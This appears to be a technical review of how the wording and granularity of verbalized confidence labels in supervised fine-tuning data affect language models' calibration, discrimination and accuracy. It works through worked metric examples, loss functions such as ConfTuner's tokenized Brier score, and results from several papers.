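# How the wording of confidence labels in fine-tuning data affects a language model's accuracy and calibration

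## How a confidence label is made and how its effect is measured

A large language model nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. It can also state, in the same output, how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers call this statement verbalized confidence. It may be a percentage, a point on a short scale, or a word or phrase such as "probably".

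Without special training, models are poor at stating how confident they are in their answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for a confidence between 0 and 1. The replies clustered in a narrow range, at values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, well above the share of correct answers.

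One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For each pair, the procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the tokens of the desired output more probable. It treats a confidence such as "70%" like any other text, as a few tokens that should follow a particular question and answer. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) demonstrated this early on with GPT-3. Of the 53 papers on verbalized confidence collected in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), 78% relied on prompting and only 14% used SFT.

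### From ten answers to one label

Suppose a model answers the trivia question "In which English county was Henry I born?" ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the answers can differ. If seven of the ten answers match the answer key, which gives Yorkshire, the target probability is 0.7. The confidence label is the text used to express that probability, and it can take several forms.

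| Format | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Numeric label | Yorkshire. Confidence: 70% |
| Coarse label, digit | Yorkshire. Confidence: 7 |
| Coarse label, word | Yorkshire. Confidence: high |
| Hedge | It is probably Yorkshire. |

Each form of label needs a rule for converting the target into a label. Writing 0.7 as "7" assumes that each step of the scale stands for a tenth. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 9, multiplying the target by nine and rounding, so 0.7 becomes a 6. In the paper's three-word version, "high" begins at two thirds, so 0.7 is labelled "high", but the label would have been "medium" if the model had got six answers right instead of seven.

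With ten samples, the number of correct answers can easily change by one through chance. A model with an even chance of answering this question correctly would still get seven or more right in about one of every six sets of ten. The standard error of the 0.7 estimate is about 0.14, so the second digit of "70%" carries little information about this question. Wang and colleagues use fifty samples per question in their main experiments, which lowers the standard error to about 0.06. They put the collection time at roughly 147 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for ten samples per question.

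Each training example also needs an answer to go with the label. Steyvers and colleagues use the most frequent of the ten answers, right or wrong, and write it in the form "The answer is [x] and my confidence score is [ĉ]". Wang and colleagues also keep both right and wrong answers. They train the model on every confidence label, but on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right, so that the model can learn low confidence from its wrong answers without learning to give them.

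### Where the target probability comes from

The success rate over repeated samples is only one possible source for the 0.7. Lin and colleagues used a cruder measure, the model's accuracy on a whole type of question. They sorted arithmetic problems into sub-tasks, sampled 100 questions from each, and gave every question in a sub-task the same target. They acknowledge that, as a result, 10 × 10 might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

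A success rate for each question avoids that, but it assigns the same number to every answer the model might give. If the question about Henry I's birthplace has a target of 0.7, a training example with the wrong answer, "Kent", also carries 0.7. The third source, correctness of the single answer, gives "Yorkshire" 1 and "Kent" 0. This separates right from wrong answers as sharply as possible, but it discards the information that the model usually gets the question right.

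Confidence targets often combine measures. Wang and colleagues average the success rate with the correctness of the single answer, which here gives 0.85 for "Yorkshire" and 0.35 for "Kent". Over the ten samples, these targets still average 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues first measure agreement, the share of samples that match the most frequent answer. They then use the accuracy of answers with that level of agreement as the target, plus a little random noise. The correction can be large. In their illustration, agreement of 8 out of 10 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, corresponds to an accuracy of 0.35.

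### Three scores

The fine-tuned model then answers N new questions. For answer i, cᵢ is the confidence the model states, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its size n_b:

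ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared error of each answer:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

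For ECE and the Brier score lower is better. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It writes "90%" under six answers, of which five are right, and "40%" under the other four, of which two are right. Accuracy is 0.83 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × |0.83 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.40| = 0.08. The squared errors add up to 1.90, for a Brier score of 0.19. AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in ten pairs, the same confidence in nine and the lower confidence in two. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 14.5/21 = 0.69. The table compares these results with those from two other ways of labelling the same ten answers.

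| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" on six answers (five right), "40%" on four (two right) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| "70%" on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| "95%" on every right answer, "85%" on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

A model that is right 70% of the time and writes "70%" under every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so its labels don't help a user tell which answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026) gives this as the reason to report AUROC, which measures discrimination, together with ECE and the Brier score. Wang and colleagues came close to this case with a model they trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) and tested on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Its ECE was 0.023 because its confidence stayed near its overall accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.59. When they added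 an SFT stage before the reinforcement learning, AUROC improved to 0.76 while ECE worsened to 0.136, so ECE alone would have made the extra stage look like a failure.

A model's confidence can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones but be poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong discrimination with high ECE in several open models, though it took confidence from output probabilities and self-evaluation, apparently not from written labels. This is arguably a lesser problem than a constant "70%", because a table that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy can correct the numbers afterwards, but it can't make a constant label distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

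The Brier score responds to both faults, which is why the last two rows of the table come out almost equal. A standard decomposition pulls them apart: the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit (called resolution) for sorting answers into groups of different accuracy. For the "90%" and "40%" model that is 0.21 + 0.007 − 0.027 = 0.19. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. The signal based on consensus across the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. (The pooled ECEs came from different sets of questions for each signal, so that near-tie is somewhat loose.)

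ECE depends on the number of groups, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. Steyvers and colleagues use eleven groups, Wang and colleagues use ten of equal width, and *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten of equal size, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. A good AUROC over a mixed set of questions need not mean that confidence tracks the particular answer. In a simulation with 100,000 questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer. The score reached an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.83. A model that learned success-rate targets perfectly would behave the same way.

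### Turning words back into numbers

All three formulas need confidence values that are numbers or can at least be ranked. Researchers must convert a label such as "high" back to a number before they can subtract an outcome from it. Lin and colleagues used five words for five equal intervals and converted each word to the midpoint of its interval. Wang and colleagues converted low, medium and high to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which prompts its models without fine-tuning them, prints a range beside each of ten phrases, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". Hedges that don't come from a fixed list have no assigned values, and in studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

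The numbers assigned to the labels directly affect ECE and the Brier score. If "high" counts as 0.75, a model that is right every time it writes "high" still has a gap of 0.25 for that label, and training cannot remove it. AUROC does not depend on these numbers because it uses only the order of the labels, but three words produce many ties, and each tie counts as only half a correctly ranked pair. A coarse label can therefore score worse than a percentage on every measure, even when the model has learned exactly what the examples contained.

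### What a comparison has to hold fixed

An experiment comparing "70%" with "high" must train on both labels with the same target probabilities, because the effect of the target's source is large enough to hide the effect of the format. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini twice with the same numeric label, once with raw agreement as the target and once with agreement converted into observed accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, ECE was 0.31 with raw agreement and 0.05 after the conversion, while AUROC barely differed (0.65 and 0.68).

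Wang and colleagues compared five sources of confidence targets, all in the same numeric format, and AUROC after training ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. The variant that scored 0.58 was also trained only on correct answers and for half as many steps, so the source of its targets does not explain the whole gap. Without that variant, the range is 0.71 to 0.80. That difference is still large enough to confound a comparison between one paper's percentages and another paper's words if their targets came from different sources.

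An evaluation should also track the answers themselves. Accuracy measures how fine-tuning affects the answers, while calibration measures how well the confidence fits them. A change in one can be mistaken for a change in the other. For example, a model that labels every answer "90%" and gets 70% right has an ECE of 0.20. If its accuracy rises to 85%, its ECE drops to 0.05 even though its labels are the same.

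Lin and colleagues avoided the difficulty by scoring confidence against a fixed set of answers that GPT-3 had given before fine-tuning. Steyvers and colleagues had the model answer again after fine-tuning. On new questions of the kinds it had trained on, accuracy changed by 0.01, within the margin of error, while ECE fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by 0.17. One would expect little change in accuracy when a model is trained on its own most frequent answers.

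However, accuracy can also change. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B on targets derived from agreement among samples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed near its starting values on both measures. But the control gave readable output on only 66 of 498 questions, compared with 470 for the model trained on correct targets, and the paper lists more regular formatting among the side effects of correct targets. Some of the 23-point accuracy gain may therefore come from more readable output rather than better answers.

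## How a model learns to write a percentage

Supervised fine-tuning makes the "70" in "Confidence: 70%" more probable in the same way as the "Yorkshire" before it. The quantity that it reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token in the training text)

Suppose for now that every number from 0 to 100 is one token, and that the label is "70". If a model gives "70" a probability of 0.2 and "71" the remaining 0.8, its loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The loss would be the same if the model gave the 0.8 to "5", even though its stated confidence would then usually be off by 65 points instead of one. Cross-entropy rewards only exact matches, as *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) notes, so all wrong numbers count as equally wrong.

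The loss doesn't reward a model for learning that 70 and 71 are close, but the model may learn it anyway. Both numbers appeared often in its training text before fine-tuning, and training that makes one more probable may also make the other more probable. One early result suggests that the order of the labels matters little to this kind of training. In 2022, Lin and colleagues tried five ordered words, from "lowest" to "highest", and five names with no order ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan", "tom"). The names worked very slightly better, so they used names in all their experiments with words.

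The label is also a tiny part of what the model learns from. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its answer, and ordinary fine-tuning gives each of them the same weight as a confidence token. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, gave the confidence tokens extra weight when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. Without the extra weight, ECE on three benchmarks outside the training data rose from 0.113 to 0.129 and AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.768, so weighting all tokens equally seems to do only a little harm.

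### Why the most common label wins

A larger problem arises when questions that look alike to the model carry different labels. The following example is a calculation, not an experiment. Take a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, of which 40% carry the label "100", 30% carry "60" and 30% carry "20". The model has to give the same probabilities q to the labels on every one of these questions, and its average loss is

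−(0.4 × ln q₁₀₀ + 0.3 × ln q₆₀ + 0.3 × ln q₂₀)

The loss is lowest, at 1.09, when the probabilities match the shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that put 0.98 on "60" and 0.01 on each of the others would have a loss of 3.23.

The trained model then has to write one number. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, writes "100" every time. If the labels are accurate, the model gets 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 64% of these questions right, so it is overconfident by 36 points on each one, even though training has minimized the loss. Expected-value decoding averages the labels, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 64.

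Sampling the label from the model's probabilities still gives poor calibration, with an ECE of 0.29. The average confidence is then 64, but answers marked "100" are as likely to be right as those marked "20". Many evaluations sample at a temperature below 1, which moves the output back towards the most common label. Greedy decoding is also unlikely to produce "64", because that number is not among the labels (GPT-3 apparently wrote only percentages that it had seen in training).

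The same happens with words. If the three labels are "high", "medium" and "low" in the same shares, greedy decoding writes "high" for every answer. Expected-value decoding, with the labels set to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, gives 0.525, which is below the true 0.64 because "high" counts as only 0.75.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the labels of similar questions are. It matters most when each label records only whether a single answer was right, because every label is then "100" or "0". A model that gets 70% of a group of similar questions right will learn to give "100" a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding will write "100" for all of them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a similar result, in which Gemma 3 4B stated either 5% or 95% after fine-tuning. Its training targets came from agreement among samples, so they could take values in between, but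 a training set with mostly extreme labels could produce the same result.

### Reading the whole distribution

If the trained model's probabilities are right and the error comes only from choosing a single token, the easiest fix is to change the decoding rather than the training. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) proposed this for models that rate summaries from 1 to 5. Lin and colleagues had already tried it on confidence in 2022 by averaging over GPT-3's five most probable tokens. The table gives their results on two sets of arithmetic questions unlike those in the training data. The calibration error in the table is similar to ECE but uses groups of equal size.

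| Labels | Test questions | Brier, greedy | Brier, expected value | Calibration error, greedy | Calibration error, expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Several correct answers | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.164 | 0.146 |
| Percentages | Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Five names | Several correct answers | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.217 |
| Five names | Multiplication and division | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.133 |

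The gains are much smaller than the 36 points in the calculation, and in one case calibration gets worse. This is less surprising given that all questions in a sub-task shared one target, so similar questions seldom had different labels and the most probable percentage was probably close to the average. The difference between the two ways of decoding was larger when the model had seen few examples.

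Expected-value decoding also requires the token probabilities, which a user who sees only the text does not have. That user still sees "Confidence: 100%" when the average is 64%. Lin and colleagues describe the method as less in the spirit of verbalized confidence.

### When a number is several tokens

Many models write "70" as two tokens, "7" and "0", and the loss is then the sum of the losses on the two digits. A near miss can get partial credit, but the amount depends on which digits match as well as how close the number is. If the label is "70", a model that leans towards "71" has the first digit right, while one that leans towards "69" has both digits wrong, though each number is one point away. "10" and "100" also share a first digit, though they are 90 points apart.

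The measured effects of number tokenization come from models that predict physical or economic quantities, or the behaviour of computer systems, not confidence. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) found that a vocabulary with a separate token for each number from 0 to 999 was far less effective than a few digit tokens. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) only hypothesizes that vocabularies without single-digit tokens make numerical prediction worse. It is unclear whether either point applies to confidence, where a model has only about a hundred values to learn.

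Both papers also give reasons to use cross-entropy. *Decoding-based Regression* shows that a model trained with it can predict numbers well. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* describes an advantage of a loss that ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one: a few quantities with very large values cannot dominate the training. This advantage mostly disappears for confidence, which always runs from 0 to 100.

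### Losses that take distance into account

Several recent methods change the loss so that it penalizes near misses less than larger errors. Number Token Loss, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes, adds a second term to cross-entropy. In one version, the term is the squared difference between the label's value and the probability-weighted average of the number tokens' values. This term can be zero even when the model is wrong, for example when the label is 5 and the model puts half its probability on "0" and half on "10". *DEL* (2026) discusses another version, which multiplies the probability of each wrong digit by its distance from the right one. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), which trains models to score images, instead changes the target to give some probability to digits near the right one.

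A loss meant to produce calibrated numbers should use squared error, not just any measure of distance. In the example with 100, 60 and 20, the single number with the smallest average squared distance from the labels is their mean, 64, which equals the share of correct answers. The number with the smallest average absolute distance is the median, 60, and greedy decoding after cross-entropy training gives the most common label, 100.

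### ConfTuner and the tokenized Brier score

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply squared error directly to the confidence tokens. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to N. At that position the method takes the model's scores for the N + 1 confidence tokens, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities q₀ to q_N that sum to 1. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

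loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score the model should expect if it draws its confidence at random from q. No target probability appears in it, so there is no need to sample each question ten or a hundred times.

It may seem odd that a model could learn to write "64" from outcomes that are always 1 or 0. Let η be the true probability that the answer is right, and c the confidence value i/N of one of the tokens. The average penalty for stating c is

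η(1 − c)² + (1 − η)c² = (c − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest for the confidence value nearest to η. The full loss is the average of these penalties weighted by the model's probabilities, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that value. Greedy and expected-value decoding then give the same result.

For the group of questions with 64% correct answers, the average penalty is 0.230 for stating "64", 0.232 for "60" and 0.360 for "100". It would be 0.341 with the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 that minimize cross-entropy. On a scale from 0 to 9, the penalty is lowest for "6", which stands for 0.67.

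The proof says where the minimum is, and training may not get there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data, architecture and optimization also matter. One difficulty follows from the formula: the push on each confidence token is proportional to the probability it already has, so a token that the model almost never writes will hardly move. Cross-entropy has the opposite property, and pushes the labelled token hardest when it is improbable. A model that starts out stating little besides 0.85 to 0.95 could therefore take a long time to learn low confidence from the tokenized Brier score. (A related obstacle in reinforcement learning is the reason Wang and colleagues put a stage of SFT, CalibSFT, before it.)

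#### Calibration and accuracy

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which typically need several steps of reasoning, with one answer to each. Llama learned to express confidence as a percentage, while the other two learned a scale from 0 to 9. The paper gives no reason for this difference, though the formula requires each level to be a single token. Training took four minutes on four GPUs.

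The comparison includes two earlier fine-tuning methods. SaySelf estimates confidence for each question from many sampled answers, and LACIE trains on preferences between answers that a model has judged to sound confident or unconfident. Li and colleagues retrained both on HotpotQA. They tested everything on HotpotQA and four other datasets, which cover trivia, school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows averages over all five datasets, and the accuracies are for prompts that ask for a percentage.

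| Model | Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No fine-tuning | 0.277 | 0.592 | 59.8% |
| | LACIE | 0.239 | 0.623 | 48.0% |
| | SaySelf | 0.249 | 0.592 | 58.5% |
| | ConfTuner | 0.108 | 0.674 | 57.5% |
| Qwen | No fine-tuning | 0.378 | 0.616 | 56.7% |
| | LACIE | 0.340 | 0.646 | 56.2% |
| | SaySelf | 0.341 | 0.619 | 56.3% |
| | ConfTuner | 0.287 | 0.686 | 56.1% |
| Ministral | No fine-tuning | 0.439 | 0.522 | 53.9% |
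| | LACIE | 0.368 | 0.580 | 48.5% |
| | SaySelf | 0.406 | 0.574 | 52.9% |
| | ConfTuner | 0.188 | 0.681 | 53.3% |

ConfTuner has the best average ECE and AUROC on all three models. The "54.7% improvement in ECE" in the paper's summary is the relative drop from LACIE's 0.239 to 0.108 on LLaMA. Average accuracy falls by about two points on LLaMA and by less than one on the others, so better answers can't explain the better ECE. Accuracy falls more on StrategyQA, the test of implicit reasoning, by three to six points on all three models.

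The results are also uneven. On HotpotQA, LLaMA's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, which is still very poor for the kind of question it was trained on. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.51, close to chance, while LACIE reached 0.61. LLaMA also needed an extra cross-entropy term to keep its output close to the original model's, apparently because it otherwise left out the confidence or repeated itself. The same term made Ministral worse.

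The comparisons with SaySelf and LACIE don't isolate the effect of the loss, because both methods also differ from ConfTuner in their training examples and the source of their confidence targets. Neither method trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the same 2,000 answers as ConfTuner.

#### Other formats

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA a second time on the 0 to 9 scale. ECE was 0.061, compared with 0.041 for percentages, and AUROC was 0.725 compared with 0.738. They call the advantage of percentages marginal.

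They also asked the LLaMA model trained on percentages to state its confidence in other ways. With "low", "medium" and "high", its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.674 with percentages and the original model's 0.572 with words. When it expressed doubt in its own phrasing and GPT-4o converted the phrases into percentages, AUROC was 0.682 and ECE 0.148. These results test transfer, because all the confidence labels in training were numbers. The tokenized Brier score could also be applied to words if each word were a single token with a value attached.

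Where the model stated its confidence mattered more than which scale it used. Average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177 when the model had to state its confidence before its answer.

#### A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Xi and colleagues compared ConfTuner with SFT on numeric labels, using a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Their own labels come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations just before the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They also tried the more usual labels, the success rate over repeated samples. They trained the model on TriviaQA with every method. The last three columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

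| Training | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| SFT on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| SFT on probe estimates | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 | 0.154 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

The last two rows are the closest comparison, because both methods started from the same version of Qwen3-14B. The run on success rates started from the base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The differences in ECE are within the margins of error, but ConfTuner is better on AUROC and the Brier score outside TriviaQA, where accuracy was the same, 25.8%. ConfTuner's figures come from a single run, so the comparison is modest evidence for the tokenized Brier score. It is stronger evidence that cross-entropy can produce well-calibrated percentages if the labels are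 good.

Training with cross-entropy can produce inaccurate percentages when questions with similar activations carry different labels. This is less likely with the probe's estimates, which depend only on the model's activations, so questions with similar activations tend to get similar labels. Success rates also reflect differences that the activations don't encode, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can only memorize these question by question. In line with this, they found that models reproduced labels ranked by the probe more closely. On training questions that the original model almost never got right, a model trained on success rates differed from its training labels by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for one trained on the probe's estimates. They note that the experiment is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

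ConfTuner had one clear disadvantage in this test: the model sometimes gave two conflicting confidences in the same response. ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final confidence, but about 22% of responses also mentioned one in the reasoning before the answer. In 28% of those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. The corresponding figure was 0.1% after SFT on the probe's estimates, for which Xi and colleagues had rewritten both numbers in the training examples. In a typical case, the ConfTuner model reasoned that its confidence was "maybe around 60%" and then stated 20%.

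## How many levels a confidence scale should have

A confidence scale of whole percentages has 101 levels, while one of "low", "medium" and "high" has three. With fewer levels, answers that differ in their chance of being right share a label, which loses information. This loss matters little if the other errors in the labels are much larger.

### The cost of rounding

Suppose a model computes the true probability η that each of its answers is right, but has to round it to one of a few labels. As in the calculation for ConfTuner, the average Brier penalty for stating confidence c is (c − η)² + η(1 − η). Only the first term depends on the label, so rounding adds the average of (c − η)² to the Brier score.

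Take a bin of width w, such as the 0.2 between 0.6 and 0.8, with a label that stands for the midpoint. If the true probabilities are spread evenly within the bin, the distance x between η and the midpoint is equally likely to take any value from −w/2 to w/2. Its average square is

added Brier = (1/w) × ∫ x² dx (from −w/2 to w/2) = w²/12

Rounding also creates ties, which lower AUROC. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, AUROC is 5/6 − w²/3.

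| Levels | Width of a bin | Added Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |
| No rounding | – | 0 | 0.83 |

Without rounding, the Brier score would be 0.167, because outcomes are uncertain even when a model reports every probability exactly. Rounding to three levels raises the score to 0.176. Adding levels beyond ten barely improves it.

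ECE is zero in every row because the average probability within each bin equals the bin's midpoint. A coarse label can therefore be perfectly calibrated, and all of the loss comes from poorer discrimination.

Coarse labels can do worse than this when the true probabilities are not spread evenly over the whole scale. If a set of questions is easy enough that every true probability lies between 2/3 and 1, a model with three words writes "high" every time and its AUROC is 0.5. If the probabilities are spread evenly over that range, a model that stated them exactly would have an AUROC of 0.70. A developer could avoid this loss by moving the boundaries so that each word covers the same number of answers, but the words would then stand for unequal intervals.

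### The cost of misreading a label

Assigning the wrong number to a word causes a larger error than rounding does. If "high" covers 2/3 to 1, its midpoint is 0.83. But a model may get many questions right nearly every time, so that its "high" answers are right 95% of the time. Reading "high" as 0.83 then adds (0.95 − 0.83)² = 0.014 to the Brier score of those answers, while rounding to three levels adds 0.009 on average. It also leaves a calibration gap of 0.12 for that label, where rounding alone leaves none. Wang and colleagues assign "high" a value of 0.75, which would widen the gap to 0.20 and add 0.04 to the Brier score.

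Narrower bins limit the error from treating a label as the midpoint of its bin. If the true probabilities lie inside the bin, their average can differ from the midpoint by at most half the bin's width, which is 0.17 for three levels, 0.10 for five and 0.025 for steps of 0.05. A table of observed accuracies can also correct the error, but a person who sees only the word "high" in a reply doesn't have that table.

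### Precision and noise

Finer labels are only useful if the targets behind them are accurate. At a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of a target is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Squaring these gives 0.021 and 0.004, which can be compared directly with the rounding errors in the table. With ten samples, the squared error from sampling in a single label is more than twice that from rounding to three levels, and about a hundred times that from rounding to steps of 0.05.

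The sampling variance from n samples, averaged over evenly spread probabilities, is 1/(6n), which equals the mean squared rounding error when the scale has √(n/2) levels. By this standard, ten samples per question are enough for about two levels, fifty for five and a hundred for about seven. Steps of 0.05 would need 800.

Sampling noise also puts some questions in the wrong bin. On a scale of five equal bins, a question with a true probability of 0.7 belongs in the fourth, which runs from 0.6 to 0.8. It gets that label 47% of the time with ten samples and 87% of the time with fifty.

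When targets are noisy, it is safer to conclude that precision beyond a certain point is useless but harmless than to conclude that coarse labels are better. Rounding a noisy number leaves most of the noise in place and adds rounding error. The noise also partly averages out in training, since a model that sees many similar questions labelled "60%", "70%" and "80%" can learn what they have in common.

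An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini with and without the random noise they normally add to the training targets. On TriviaQA, the model trained with noise wrote 81 different confidence values, and the one trained without it wrote only 12, probably because agreement among ten samples can take only ten values. Across all the test sets, AUROC was 0.76 with the noise and 0.77 without, and calibration did not measurably change either. Twelve levels were apparently enough to express all the information this model had about whether its answers were correct.

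### Five words from calibrated probabilities

*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) trained models on five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", each covering a fifth of the range from 0 to 1.

The first step samples 100 answers to each question from the model and counts how often each distinct answer occurs. For the question about Henry I's birthplace, "Yorkshire" might have a frequency of 0.7 and "Kent" 0.2. This gives right and wrong answers to the same question different targets, which a single success rate for the question would not. The second step converts frequencies into probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the observed accuracy at each frequency. The third step adds the phrase for the resulting probability after each answer and trains the model on the result with ordinary SFT.

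Hager and colleagues tested Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. The table compares the trained models with the same models prompted to state their confidence in words. The last two columns give the accuracy of the answers labelled "high" or "very high".

| Model and test | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | Top labels, prompted | Top labels, trained |
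|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% | 64.3% | 76.6% |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 75.9% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% | 71.2% | 83.3% |

Before training, the labels had very little relation to accuracy. On SocialIQA, Llama was right on 68.4% of the answers it gave the lowest label and 65.1% of those it gave the highest. After training, AUROC rose in all four tests and was higher than that of semantic clustering, which samples 20 answers to every test question and groups them by meaning. Five levels are enough to give useful information about whether an answer is right.

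Accuracy fell in all four tests, by eight points for Llama on MMLU. Hager and colleagues see no notable drop, and the other methods they ran on that test scored only 51% to 56%. The size of the loss therefore depends on which method is the fair comparison.

They report no ECE, arguing that five phrases have no obvious numerical values. Lin and colleagues had used the midpoints of five equal intervals, which would have worked here too. They instead assess calibration by plotting accuracy for each label, and the plots show accuracy rising with stated confidence.

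#### Why calibrated targets matter more with few levels

Converting frequency to probability raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. This was unexpected because a curve that never decreases cannot reverse the order of any two answers, so it should improve calibration without affecting discrimination. When Steyvers and colleagues made a similar conversion with numeric labels, calibration improved and discrimination changed little.

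The fixed bins probably explain this. On many questions, an overconfident model gives the same answer nearly every time, so most uncorrected frequencies fall into "very high confidence" and the other four labels are rare. Correcting the frequencies spreads them over more labels. A percentage scale gives 0.90 and 0.98 different labels whether or not the frequencies are corrected.

The conversion made no difference when a model's frequencies already matched its accuracy. Instruct-T5, a smaller model that Hager and colleagues trained, had an AUROC of 0.751 both with and without it.

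#### Including wrong answers

Including wrong answers in the training examples gives the model more cases of low confidence to learn from, but it also trains the model to give wrong answers. Hager and colleagues measured this trade-off on 15 short-answer tasks, taking 1,000 samples per question and adding zero to three wrong answers for each.

| Wrong answers per question | AUROC, Instruct-T5 | Accuracy, Instruct-T5 | AUROC, FLAN-T5 | Accuracy, FLAN-T5 |
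|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.723 | 52.9% | 0.868 | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.737 | 48.6% | 0.876 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.751 | 44.9% | 0.873 | 61.4% |
| 3 | 0.757 | 44.7% | 0.883 | 61.1% |

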